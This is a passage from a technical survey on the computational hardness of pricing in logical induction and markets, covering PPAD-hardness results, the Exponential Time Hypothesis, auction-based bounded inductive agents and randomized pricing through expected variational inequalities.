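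The PURIFY gate sends its input price through two long chains of NOT gates. Every second gate lacks one of the other buyers, so its inverter gets 3/11 of a unit instead of 1/11. The first chain starts with such a gate, and the second starts with the other kind. If all goods clear exactly, two steps of the first chain turn a price of xH into (16x − 4)/3 times H, cut off at 0 and H. This multiplies the distance from x = 4/13 by 16/3, so repeated steps drive any price above 4/13 of H up to H. The second chain drives any price below 12/13 of H down towards zero. Every input price is above 4/13 of H, below 12/13 of H, or both, so at least one chain ends in a clear 0 or 1.

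This also explains the threshold of 1/11 in the result by Deligkas and colleagues. They allow the amount sold of each good to differ from the supply by up to ε. If ε were 1/11, the inverter wouldn't have to buy any of the output good, and its price would no longer be tied to the input. For every constant ε below 1/11, finding the prices is PPAD-complete. The hardness carries over to the exchange markets of Arrow and Debreu, for which Rubinstein had proved it only with an extremely small constant. A method that cleared such markets to within 9% of supply would be accurate enough for many practical purposes, but it could also be used to solve every problem in PPAD.

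*Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) raised the bound from 1/11 to 1/9 and showed that it holds even if all buyers have equal budgets. It also studied another kind of roughness, in which every good clears exactly but buyers accept slightly less than the best bundle they could afford. If they accept half the best possible utility, a polynomial-time method finds a solution by maximising the product of the buyers' utilities and then finding matching prices. If they insist on nearly all of it, the difficulty is that a buyer who accepts 90% can spend a tenth of its budget on anything. That money can disrupt a constant fraction of the gates, though not all of them.

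### When some of the prices may be wrong

A market maker with thousands of events may not mind losing a lot on a few of them, as long as its average loss per event is small. This is a weaker requirement than a limit of 24 cents on each event, but copying a circuit shows that part of the problem remains hard. If the market maker prices K copies together and the trader gains at most 24K cents in total, then the trader gains at most 24 cents on some copy, and that copy's prices solve the circuit. If the circuit has d events and we make d^99 copies, there are D = d^100 events, so a total tolerance of 24 cents × D^0.99 is still PPAD-hard. Copying can't prove hardness for a tolerance proportional to D.

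For traders with complicated programs, Rubinstein closed this gap in 2016 by proving that it is PPAD-hard to find a point whose coordinates a given function moves only slightly on average. Like the 1989 proof, his proof hides a path in the cube, but it encodes each position on the path with an error-correcting code. Any two positions then differ in a constant fraction of the prices, so a list of prices with a small average error still identifies one position. If a list is too far from every codeword to decode, the function moves it in a fixed direction that is the same for all such lists.

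Such a trader has to decode the whole list of prices at once. The traders built from circuits are much simpler, because each order depends on at most two prices besides the event's own. If a market maker may give up on enough events, it can break the circuit's loops and then price the remaining events one by one. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives explicit fractions of failed gates above which certain versions of the problem take only polynomial time.

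Below some smaller fraction, the problem is hard. The analogous result for NP is the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), which implies that satisfying nearly all of a list of constraints can be as hard as satisfying all of them. In 2016, Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured the same for PPAD. They used *generalised circuits*, whose nodes have values between 0 and 1 and whose gates copy, scale, add, subtract and compare them. In the form that later papers use, the conjecture is that for some constants τ and γ, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a fraction γ of the gates to within τ. Deligkas and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to the corresponding statement about Pure-Circuit.

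In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". According to *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026), this result is the stronger, original form of the conjecture. In that form, a quasilinear reduction turns an End-of-a-Line problem of size n into a generalised circuit not much larger than n. Any values that satisfy all but a fraction γ of the gates to within τ then reveal an end of a line.

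For bets, the trader can again order f − p shares, where f is now the gate's correct output, with comparisons smoothed into steep lines. Each failed gate gives the trader a best-case gain of more than τ² dollars. If the trader's total gain is at most γτ² dollars times the number of events, at most a fraction γ of the gates can fail. Keeping the average loss per event below γτ² dollars is therefore PPAD-hard, even against a trader with such simple rules.

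The theorem removes the condition from several earlier results:

- In Fisher markets, it is PPAD-hard to give every buyer a bundle within some constant fraction of the best one.
- In the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism, people receive equal amounts of artificial money and use it to buy chances of getting, say, a particular dormitory room. Panageas and colleagues show that approximate prices are PPAD-hard to find at some constant accuracy even if everyone rates every room 0, 1/2 or 1. An error of 1/4 is achievable in polynomial time, and with only two ratings per person even exact prices are.
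- *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) has a constant-accuracy result for games that move between states, and Anagnostides and colleagues have one for correlated equilibria.

The conjecture was also necessary for Fisher markets. Deligkas and colleagues proved that if finding prices to constant accuracy is hard for a broad class of markets, including the ones they studied, then the conjecture is true.

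### Where rough answers are cheaper

Finding an exact equilibrium in a game between two players with m strategies each is PPAD-complete, but Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that an approximate one is much easier to find. Their proof assumes payoffs between 0 and 1 and starts from any exact equilibrium. It draws k strategies for each player from that player's equilibrium probabilities, then replaces those probabilities with the frequencies in the sample.

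If k is about 2 ln(4m)/ε², there is a positive chance that this changes the payoff of every strategy by at most ε/2. Every strategy in the sample was a best response before, so it has lost at most ε/2, and any alternative has gained at most ε/2. No player can then gain more than ε by switching. Since some sample works, an algorithm that doesn't know the equilibrium can try every possible pair of samples and check each one. This takes time

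m^O(log m / ε²)

which is called quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

The sampling method does not help in small games. With 100 strategies per player and ε = 0.1, each sample has about 1,200 draws, so there are about 10^301 pairs of samples to try. An exact equilibrium takes at most about 10^60 attempts to find by trying every combination of strategies the players might use and solving linear inequalities for each. Sampling has fewer cases to try only when each player has at least about 7,000 strategies.

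Sampling reduces computation when there are few players with many strategies, because a short sample can approximate a long list of probabilities. With d separate events, each price is the probability of an event with only two outcomes. Sampling each event k times gives k + 1 possible prices per event, which leaves (k + 1)^d lists of prices to search by brute force.

For two players, Rubinstein proved in 2016 that quasi-polynomial time is close to the best possible, if End-of-a-Line is as hard as it seems. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) states the assumption, known as PPAD-ETH. It says that End-of-a-Line takes time 2^Ω̃(n), where n is the length of the two programs that describe the graph. The tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than n by a factor of some power of log n. Under this assumption, there is a constant error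 for which no deterministic algorithm runs in time

m^O((log m)^(1−ξ))

for any fixed ξ between 0 and 1. The proof turns a problem of size n into a game with roughly 2^√n strategies. For n = 10,000 that is 2^100 strategies, and m^(log₂ m) is then 2^10,000, about the time needed to search the original graph.

A small reduction in the allowed error can make an equilibrium much harder to compute. In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends on the player's own choice and on how many others make each choice. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) shows that, in such games with n players and three strategies, finding an equilibrium with error 1/n^0.99 takes polynomial time. Under PPAD-ETH, reducing the error to 1/n raises the time to n^(log^(1−o(1)) n), which is more than polynomial.

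### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

PPAD-ETH is named after an older assumption about logical formulas, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses with at most three variables each, such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to find values that make every clause true. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that this takes time 2^(εn) for some constant ε > 0, where n is the number of variables.

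That is false. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a disproof on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic also found one. For clauses of any fixed length, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) report in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms count all the solutions in time

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The version that OpenAI checked with the proof assistant Lean has (log log n)² in place of log log n, according to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), but either version disproves the hypothesis. If we ignore the constant factor and use natural logarithms, the exponent in the sharper version, with log log n, is about 0.71n for a million variables and still 0.36n for 10^100 variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) notes that neither algorithm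 is meant to be run.

PPAD-ETH is a separate assumption, but the new algorithms also affect it. We can express the condition that a node is an end of a line other than the given one as a 3SAT formula. The formula encodes each step of the two programs, so its number of variables is proportional to n. An algorithm that counts solutions can also find one by fixing the variables one at a time and keeping the count above zero. End-of-a-Line can therefore be solved in the running time above, up to constants in the exponent, which rules out any assumption that it takes time 2^(εn).

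The new exponent is smaller than n only by a factor of √(log n)/log log n, and the tilde in PPAD-ETH allows for losses of that size, so the new algorithms don't refute the assumption behind Rubinstein's lower bound. That assumption is also stronger than the bound needs, because a game algorithm that beat the bound would solve End-of-a-Line in time 2^(n^c) for some c below 1, a far greater saving than the new algorithms achieve. Brunner and colleagues recover many of the lower bounds for NP problems in a similar way, with slightly smaller exponents. They replace ETH with a hypothesis from 1990 that rules out only savings of this larger kind.

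For the traders built from generalised circuits, we now know fairly precisely how long rough pricing takes. Each order depends on only a few prices and each price needs only a few digits, so pricing d events to a constant accuracy can be written as a 3SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to d. The new algorithms therefore find the prices in time 2^O(d log log d / √(log d)), slightly less than exponential. For the lower bound, the quasilinear PCP theorem turns an End-of-a-Line problem of size n into a pricing problem with only slightly more than n events. Under PPAD-ETH, finding prices that allow even a small constant average loss per event therefore takes time 2^Ω̃(d). The two exponents differ only by powers of log d.

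The lower bound still depends on an unproved assumption. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released on October 6 brings us closer to proving that P differs from NP. The query bounds need no such assumption, and the new algorithms don't change them, because a 3SAT algorithm can help a market maker only if the market maker can read the trader's program and write it as a formula.

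## Cheaper standards for a bounded reasoner, 2017 to 2025

Even rough prices are hard to find when one trader bets on many events, so a reasoner with limited time may do better with an easier task. Several proposals since 2017 keep the main idea of logical induction, that a reasoner's beliefs are good if no efficient trader can exploit them. They either weaken the requirements on the market maker or assume that it has help.

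### Logical induction as running code

The original algorithm does run on small examples. Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a short implementation, written for simplicity rather than speed.

Suppose a trader orders 8 − 10p shares at price p, buying or selling at most one. With a tolerance of one cent, the package's brute-force search returns exactly 4/5. If the search tries candidates in order of denominator (0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3 and so on), 4/5 is the eleventh. With 20 sentences and one such trader for each, the search may have to try 11^20 lists of prices. The formula that enforces a trader's budget also grows exponentially with the number of sentences, because it contains many copies of the trader's formula.

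The package has the user supply a trader at each update instead of listing all polynomial-time traders, so its prices withstand only the traders supplied. In the package's example, after the first update, a share in "the sky is blue" costs $1, while a share in "the sky is blue or the sky is green" costs nothing. A trader who bought the second share and sold the first would make a guaranteed profit, but the user had not supplied such a trader.

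### Models that describe part of the world

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a list of complete models, each of which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. Kosoy (2017) points out in *Forecasting using incomplete models* that such a forecaster needs more computing time than any model on its list. It is guaranteed to learn the truth only if the world is simpler than the forecaster.

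Kosoy uses incomplete models instead. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences, and it is true if the set contains the real process. For example, a model of a bit sequence could require every second bit to copy the one before it and leave the other bits unconstrained. Those other bits may follow a rule too complex for the forecaster or come from an adversary who reads the forecasts.

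By the theorem, for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster that learns every true model on the list. With probability 1, the distance between its forecast and the nearest distribution that the model allows, given the observations so far, tends to zero. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their expected values for any function that changes only gradually with the sequence, rescaled each day so that it concerns the future. In the example, the forecaster becomes almost certain that the next copy will match, and that the copy a hundred pairs later will too, even if it never learns to predict the bits being copied.

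The proof replaces logical sentences with observations but keeps the traders, whom Kosoy calls gamblers. For each model, some traders make bets that profit on average if the model is true. A forecaster that prevents these traders from profiting without limit must therefore move its forecasts towards the model.

To choose a forecast, Kosoy merges the traders into one and considers, for each possible forecast, which outcomes would make that trader's bet return the most. By Kakutani's theorem, there is a forecast that gives positive probability only to the outcomes that are best for the trader at that forecast. The trader pays the bet's expected value under the forecast, which in this case equals the most the bet can return, so it can't gain. For a single event, this is the pricing rule from the first section.

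Kosoy's weights for the traders shrink more slowly than the 2^−k weights in the first section. Trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 1/((k + 1)²b³). This limits the profit of trader 50 with a budget of $1 to about $7,000, instead of more than two quadrillion dollars. The market maker in logical induction could use the same weights.

Kosoy deliberately leaves computational complexity aside, and the proof shows only that the forecasts exist. Finding them is PPAD-hard in general, as derived in the second section, because a trader may bet on many future bits at once. Writing out a full forecast also takes a lot of computation, since 20 bits have about a million possible sequences.

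The task is much easier if the forecaster predicts only the next observation. The following version is not in Kosoy's paper. Let p be the list of probabilities for the next observation, and let q_i be the list closest to p that model i allows. Trader i, who has m_i dollars, orders (m_i/4)(q_i − p) shares. The forecaster announces the p that minimises

Σ_i m_i |q_i − p|²

At this minimum, the merged trader can't gain from any outcome, so the traders' total money never grows. Finding the minimum doesn't require a fixed-point search, because the sum is a convex function of p. (The orders are monotone in the sense of the section on prediction markets.) If model i is true, trader i's money tends to grow whenever p is far from q_i, so the squared distances |q_i − p|² add up to at most 8 ln(1/f) on average, where f is the trader's initial share of the money. With 100 equally rich traders, one of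 whom bets on the copying rule, the forecaster gives the copy less than a 90% chance on at most about 1,840 days.

### An oracle that supplies the fixed point

Another approach assumes a device that does the hard part of the computation. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced an oracle that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

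This exception removes the usual paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and either answer is allowed. For the same reason, the first section's sentence about its own price settles at 50 cents.

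*Bounded oracle induction* builds a market on a version of this oracle that covers only programs with a time limit; the technical details are in *Oracle Induction Proofs*. The market is a program that outputs a random string of bits, and the price of a sentence about the bits is the probability that the string makes it true. Occasionally the program sets every bit by coin toss. Otherwise, it picks a trader and a budget at random, and the trader names a condition that the true bits should satisfy. The program then draws a string from its own distribution, restricted to strings that meet the condition. Naming a condition amounts to spending a dollar on shares in it, so at a price of 0.25 the trader gets four shares.

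The program's distribution appears in its own definition, so the prices are a fixed point. For a single bit, suppose the program tosses a coin 10% of the time, picks traders who say "1" 30% of the time and traders who say "0" 10% of the time. The remaining 50% goes to traders with no opinion, for whom it draws from its distribution unchanged. The price x of "the bit is 1" must then satisfy

x = 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.50x

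which gives x = 0.70.

With an oracle, the market can compute any such price by bisection instead of searching for it, using one oracle query per step. On day 10, with 20 bits, the construction uses 52 queries per price. Traders no longer need to write continuous formulas, because the oracle's random answers smooth out any jumps. The prices come from a single probability distribution, so they are coherent from the start.

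This approach leaves the hard computation to the oracle. For example, a program can pick random truth values for the 20 variables in a logical formula and output 1 if they satisfy it and 0 otherwise. If the formula has a solution, the program outputs 1 with a probability of at least 1/2^20, so asking the oracle whether the probability exceeds 1/2^21 determines whether a solution exists. One question therefore solves an instance of an NP-complete problem. The proof that the oracle exists also uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, with one coordinate for every question that a program might ask. Without an oracle, a market maker would itself have to find that fixed point, which has far more coordinates than a list of 20 prices.

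### One price at a time

In logical induction, a trader's order for one sentence may depend on the current prices of others. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest leaving such connections to the market. In their alternative, a trader's order for each sentence depends only on that sentence's current price, and never rises when that price does. One bisection per sentence is then enough to find the prices, as with the forecasts for separate cities.

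Traders can still use yesterday's prices. If rain cost 0.60 yesterday and no rain 0.50, a trader can offer to sell both today, but it can't make one order depend on how the other price moves in the meantime. The rotating two-event trader from the first section can't take part. Contradictions between prices therefore take several days to disappear, if they disappear at all, and the guarantee covers a smaller class of traders.

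They also change what a share pays. A share of "some number has property P" gives its owner the right to exchange it for a share of "one of these numbers has property P", for any finite list the owner chooses. For a share of "every number has property P", the opponent chooses the list instead. After enough exchanges, only statements that a computer can check remain. The price measures what people would pay to play this game, which may differ from the probability that the sentence is true.

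### An auction instead of a price list

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do not use simultaneous prices. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions. For each decision, it chooses from a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given, and the theory assigns them no value. The agent also announces an estimate of its reward.

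A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward. An agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* for a list of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation. Adding up reward minus promise over these tests gives the hypothesis's record. In the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, the record must tend to minus infinity.

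To meet them, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero, and in round n hypothesis i receives an allowance, such as 1/(n·i²). It bids the smaller of its promise and its account balance. The highest bidder pays its bid, which becomes the agent's estimate, then decides what the agent does and keeps the reward.

Suppose that in round 100 the agent can take a guaranteed 0.60 or bet on a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. The digit turns out to be 0.

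| Hypothesis | Recommends | Promise | Account | Bid | Account afterwards, before the allowance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The certain 0.60 | 0.60 | 4.00 | 0.60 | 4.00 |
| 2 | The bet on π | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 3 | The bet on π | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Hypothesis 2 wins the bidding and loses all the money in its account. If the same choice comes up in round 101, hypothesis 1 wins, pays 0.60 and gets 0.60 back. Hypothesis 2 must save its allowance, and if the choice stays the same, it can't outbid hypothesis 1 again until about round 1,100. If the digit had been 1, hypothesis 2 would have had 1.00 in its account and could have bid its full promise of 0.90 in the next round.

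Accounts never fall below zero, so the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by no more than the total allowance. With the allowance above, the excess is at most 24 over a million rounds. A hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid must have less in its account than it promised, and so less than 1. Its total allowance grows without limit, so it must have lost nearly all of that allowance in tests, as the second condition requires.

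The auction has no fixed-point problem because the bids don't depend on each other. The agent runs the hypotheses and picks the highest bid. If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to some function g(t) in round t, the agent needs time g(t)q(t), where q can grow as slowly as we like. For example, suppose g(t) is t², hypothesis i joins in round 2^i, and each hypothesis gets t² log₂ t steps. In round one million, the agent runs about 20 hypotheses for about 2 × 10^13 steps each, for a total of about 400t² steps.

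Some overhead is unavoidable. If the agent ran in time proportional to g(t), a hypothesis on the list could simulate it, recommend an option other than the one it chooses, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, which breaks the second condition if there are infinitely many rounds in which the agent has more than one option and estimates a reward below 1.

The agent can learn slowly even if each round takes little computation. Suppose hypothesis 50 needs 0.60 to win an auction and can join as early as round 51. With an allowance of 1/(n·i²), it needs more than 10^650 rounds to accumulate that much. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also satisfies the theorem and cuts the wait to about 570,000 rounds. But the total allowance is larger, so after a million rounds the agent may have overestimated its reward by up to 0.003 per round. With the slow admission in the running-time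 example, hypothesis 50 couldn't join until round 2^50, or about 10^15.

### What the auction guarantees, and what it doesn't

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a fast program can always identify an option worth at least some amount, and can compute that amount, their agent's average reward will be at least that much in the long run. This protects the agent against Dutch books in the limit. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the agent learns to treat a bet on a digit as worth 1/2.

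The agent can also handle predictions of its own behaviour. Suppose the first option pays 1/2, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first and nothing otherwise. If the agent knew the value of both options, the one it didn't pick would always be worth more. A logical inductor handles this kind of self-referential sentence by bringing its price close to a fixed point. The auction agent only has to learn that the second option pays nothing whenever the agent picks it.

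In games, the agents don't have to reach an equilibrium. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than they could each guarantee with a fixed action, some pair of these agents comes arbitrarily close to playing it. They can even cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would gain by defecting whatever the other does. The proof uses agents that test a hypothesis predicting a higher reward only in rounds when the opponent plays the most damaging reply, so the hypothesis fails. The criterion is fairly weak because it lets an agent reject a hypothesis after testing it only under these unfavourable conditions.

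The main loss compared with logical induction is coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices eventually obey the laws of probability, but the auction produces only one number per round, the estimate for the chosen option. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could restore coherence. Each round must also end with a reward. As Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note, this restricts such decision problems to logical questions that have an answer by a fixed time, whereas logical induction also prices sentences that nobody will ever prove or disprove.

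### Is a market the right model of a bounded reasoner?

Every logical inductor is arguably a market in effect, however it computes its prices. Suppose all the polynomial-time traders trade at those prices, each with a budget and a small enough weight, and one extra trader always takes the other side of their combined order. All the orders then cancel, as in a market where supply equals demand. The extra trader never runs out of money, because it loses only what the others gain, and their gains are bounded if nobody can exploit the prices.

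But the extra trader would cancel the others' orders at any prices, so this market doesn't determine the right prices. To do that, the extra trader would have to buy below them and sell above them, which it can do only if it already knows them. The argument shows that a logical inductor's prices look like market prices, but it doesn't help anyone compute them.

Another argument is that markets could explain why logic has the rules it does. In logical induction, the rules for "and", "or" and "not" are built into the test of which worlds are plausible. Suppose instead that a market deals in any goods worth between $0 and $1, and that the market maker offers every exchange that carries no risk for it. It will always accept a share of "rain tomorrow" for a share of "rain tomorrow and clouds in the morning", because the first pays whenever the second does. This corresponds to the rule that "A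 and B" implies A. Someone who sells a borrowed share must set aside $1 to cover the debt, so the position is worth $1 minus the share's price. Łukasiewicz logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, likewise defines the truth of "not A" as 1 minus the truth of A.

This market maker must also know how every trader would respond to any prices, and find a fixed point of those responses. The traders have limited computing time, but a reasoner consists of both the traders and the market maker, and the market maker does most of the computation. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes programs that would eventually compute the right decision from programs that make the best use of a particular machine. Logical induction is of the first kind. Russell and Subramanian suspected, without proof, that simple designs of the first kind would be poor starting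 points for the second.

The difficulty remains even if, as defenders of the market model can argue, the market maker is only a stand-in for many buyers and sellers who find each other and gradually settle on a price. In Scarf's markets, gradual price adjustment cycles without settling. If some other form of haggling always reached the right prices quickly, a computer could simulate it to solve every problem in PPAD quickly. Real markets may avoid the hard cases, but defenders of the model would then have to explain which cases those are.

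The auction is a better reply to the objection. It is also a market, and its auctioneer only compares bids. It takes more time than the hypotheses, but so does any reasoner that meets this criterion for all of them, and the extra factor can be tiny. The objection therefore applies much more to setting many prices at once than to markets in general.

Critics can still object that all these guarantees hold only in the limit. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory of logical induction puts no upper bound on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a given task will take. The auction allows a better estimate of the computation needed for each round, but not of the number of rounds, as the wait of hypothesis 50 shows. Oesterheld and colleagues answer that no theory could tell us how best to use,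 for example, ten hours of a particular computer's time on any problem we choose. Under Russell and Subramanian's standard, the programmer has to find the best program for a given machine, and the programmer's time is also limited.

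## Drawing the price at random, 2018 to 2026

The auction avoids fixed points by announcing a single number in each round. A market maker that prices many events together can avoid fixed points by drawing the whole list of prices at random. It then only has to limit the trader's average profit over the possible draws, but it must do so in every world.

The jumping trader from the first section buys one share below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise, and at any fixed price it gains at least 50 cents in some world. Suppose the market maker tosses a coin and posts either 49 or 50 cents:

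| | Posts $0.49, trader buys | Posts $0.50, trader sells | Average profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event is true | +0.51 | −0.50 | +0.005 |
| Event is false | −0.49 | +0.50 | +0.005 |

The trader now gains half a cent on average. Replacing 49 cents with 49.9 reduces the average gain to a twentieth of a cent, but no draw brings it to exactly zero. This works only if the event doesn't depend on the coin toss.

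### Fixed points and minimax

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, derive the main results on calibration from the single rule of choosing each forecast so that today's error can't add to past errors, whatever the outcome. This amounts to keeping a merged trader from gaining, as in defensive forecasting. If that trader's order changes continuously with the forecast, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a single forecast can do this. If the order is bounded but may jump, a random forecast can keep the trader's average gain as small as we like. The forecaster never has to draw from more than d + 3 forecasts when there are d events.

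The proof for random forecasts uses a game between two players. One picks a list of prices from a fine grid, the other picks a world, and the first pays the second the trader's profit. If the second player picks the world at random with known probabilities, the first can price each event at its probability, rounded to the grid, and the trader then makes almost nothing on average. Since this works for any probabilities, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some random choice of prices keeps the trader's average profit just as small in every world.

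| | Deterministic forecasts | Random forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical tool | Brouwer's theorem | Minimax theorem |
| Kind of calibration | Smooth | Ordinary |
| What players reach by responding to the forecasts | A Nash equilibrium on most days | A correlated equilibrium, averaged over all days |
| May the outcome depend on the day's forecast? | Yes | No |

The difference appears only with two or more events. For a single event, both theorems reduce to the argument that a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero.

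Foster and Hart describe the contrast as one between a problem in PPAD and a problem solvable in polynomial time, since the players' best random choices solve a linear program. But that program has one variable for every list of prices on the grid. With 20 events priced in cents, it has about 10^40 variables, so the minimax proof alone doesn't give a usable algorithm.

### Expected variational inequalities

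In optimisation, the condition for an unexploitable price is an example of a *variational inequality*. If s(p) is the trader's order at prices p, the task is to find a p with

s(p) · (w − p) ≤ 0 in every world w

Engineers and economists use inequalities of this form to describe traffic flows, option prices and market equilibria. Perdomo and Recht limit their tutorial to cases that a search over one price can solve, but they suggest these inequalities as a likely tool for harder cases.

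Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, relaxed the problem. An expected variational inequality asks for a probability distribution over p such that

average of s(p) · (w − p) ≤ ε in every world w

They proved that an algorithm can find one in time polynomial in the number of prices d and in log(1/ε). The trader's rule may have jumps, as long as its orders are bounded and quick to compute.

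### Small steps

A much simpler algorithm uses the price adjustment that went round in circles in the first two sections. The market maker starts from any list of prices and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction of the order, clipping the result to stay between 0 and 1:

p_(k+1) = clip(p_k + η s(p_k))

Here η is a small positive number. After visiting N lists of prices, the market maker picks one at random, each with equal probability, and posts it.

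To bound the trader's profit, fix a world w and follow the distance from the prices to w. Clipping never increases this distance, so

|p_(k+1) − w|² ≤ |p_k − w|² − 2η s(p_k) · (w − p_k) + η²|s(p_k)|²

The middle term contains the trader's profit at p_k. Apart from the small last term, the prices therefore move towards w whenever the trader profits in w, and they can't get closer than zero distance. Let D be the starting distance and G the length of the largest order. Adding up the N steps and dividing by 2ηN gives

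average profit in w ≤ D²/(2ηN) + ηG²/2

With η = D/(G√N), the right-hand side is DG/√N. This bounds ordinary regret, with w as the best fixed choice in hindsight. Zhang and colleagues point out that any learning method with low regret could replace these steps.

In the two-event example, the trader orders 1/2 − b shares of A and a − 1/2 shares of B. D is at most √2 and G is at most √2/2, so the expected profit is at most 1/√N. With 10,000 steps and η = 0.02, this bound is one cent.

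The prices themselves need not settle. From (0.6, 0.5), they circle the fixed point (1/2, 1/2) about once every 314 steps. Their distance from it grows from 0.1 to 0.5 over the first 8,000 steps or so, and then they reach the edge of the square. A random draw still works because the trader's gains on one side of the circle offset its losses on the other. Four equally likely lists of prices are enough to show this:

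| Prices drawn | Order | Profit if both events are true | Profit if only A is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.6, 0.5) | Buy 0.1 of B | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | Sell 0.1 of A | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| (0.4, 0.5) | Sell 0.1 of B | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | Buy 0.1 of A | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

In the other two worlds every sign is reversed, so the averages are zero there too.

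Against this trader, the market maker can post the average of the visited prices instead of drawing one at random. In each world the trader's profit is a linear function of the prices, so its profit at the average price equals its average profit. Zhang and colleagues show that averaging works whenever the trader's profit in each world is a convex function of the prices, since its profit at the average is then no more than its average profit. This covers matching pennies, which corresponds to the two-event trader, and a wider class of zero-sum games. But averaging fails against the jumping trader. The average of 49 and 50 cents is 49.5 cents, and at that price the trader buys a share and can gain 50.5 cents.

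### A search for something that doesn't exist

The number of small steps grows with 1/ε². To get growth with log(1/ε) instead, Zhang and colleagues use "ellipsoid against hope", a method that Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden published in 2008 for computing correlated equilibria.

For pricing, the algorithm searches for a list of probabilities x under which the trader would make at least ε on average at every list of prices. No such x exists, because the market maker could post x itself as the prices and leave the trader an average profit of zero. The algorithm still takes the centre of the remaining region as its candidate, runs the trader with that candidate as the prices, and discards every x under which the trader's order would lose money on average.

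The section on prediction markets used these same cuts to find prices against monotone demand. An unexploitable price survived every cut in that case, but here no point has to survive, and the region keeps shrinking. Once it is small enough, some weighting of the visited prices must solve the expected inequality. If none did, the minimax theorem would give an x at which the trader makes more than ε at every visited price. A small cube of points near x would then have survived all the cuts, making the region larger than it is. A linear program with one variable per visited price finds the weights.

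For 20 events and orders of up to one share each, the standard analysis gives these upper limits on the number of steps:

| Tolerance on the trader's total profit | Small steps | Ellipsoid steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 cent | 1,000,000 | 7,000 |
| 0.1 cents | 100,000,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.01 cents | 10,000,000,000 | 11,000 |

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call the ellipsoid method slow in practice, because each step takes much more arithmetic. They recommend regret-based methods for large problems.

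The market maker can do better than break even against some traders. Consider a trend-follower that orders p − 1/2 shares at price p, so it buys when the price is above 50 cents and sells when it is below. If the market maker posts a price of $0 or $1 with equal probability, the trader either sells half a share for nothing or buys half a share for 50 cents. It loses 25 cents on average whether or not the event happens, while no fixed price could make it lose in both cases.

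*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) identifies the traders for whom this is possible. The Minty condition requires a list of prices p* such that, whatever the current prices, the trader's order never points away from p*. Monotone demand guarantees that such a p* exists. Some random draw of prices makes the trader lose on average in every world exactly when there is no such p*.

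### Passing infinitely many tests

Farina and Perdomo use expected variational inequalities to extend defensive forecasting to many events. As in the kernel method of the third section, the forecaster merges an infinite family of traders into one, whose order depends on all the errors so far. Each day, the forecaster finds a distribution over forecasts that keeps the merged trader's expected profit below a small tolerance in every world, then draws the day's forecast from that distribution. The total error on every test in the family then grows only as √T.

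The tolerance can stay constant from day to day. Even solving the inequality exactly lets the sum of the squared errors grow by up to a constant each day, so a constant tolerance changes the bound only by a constant factor. In logical induction, by contrast, the tolerances must have a finite sum.

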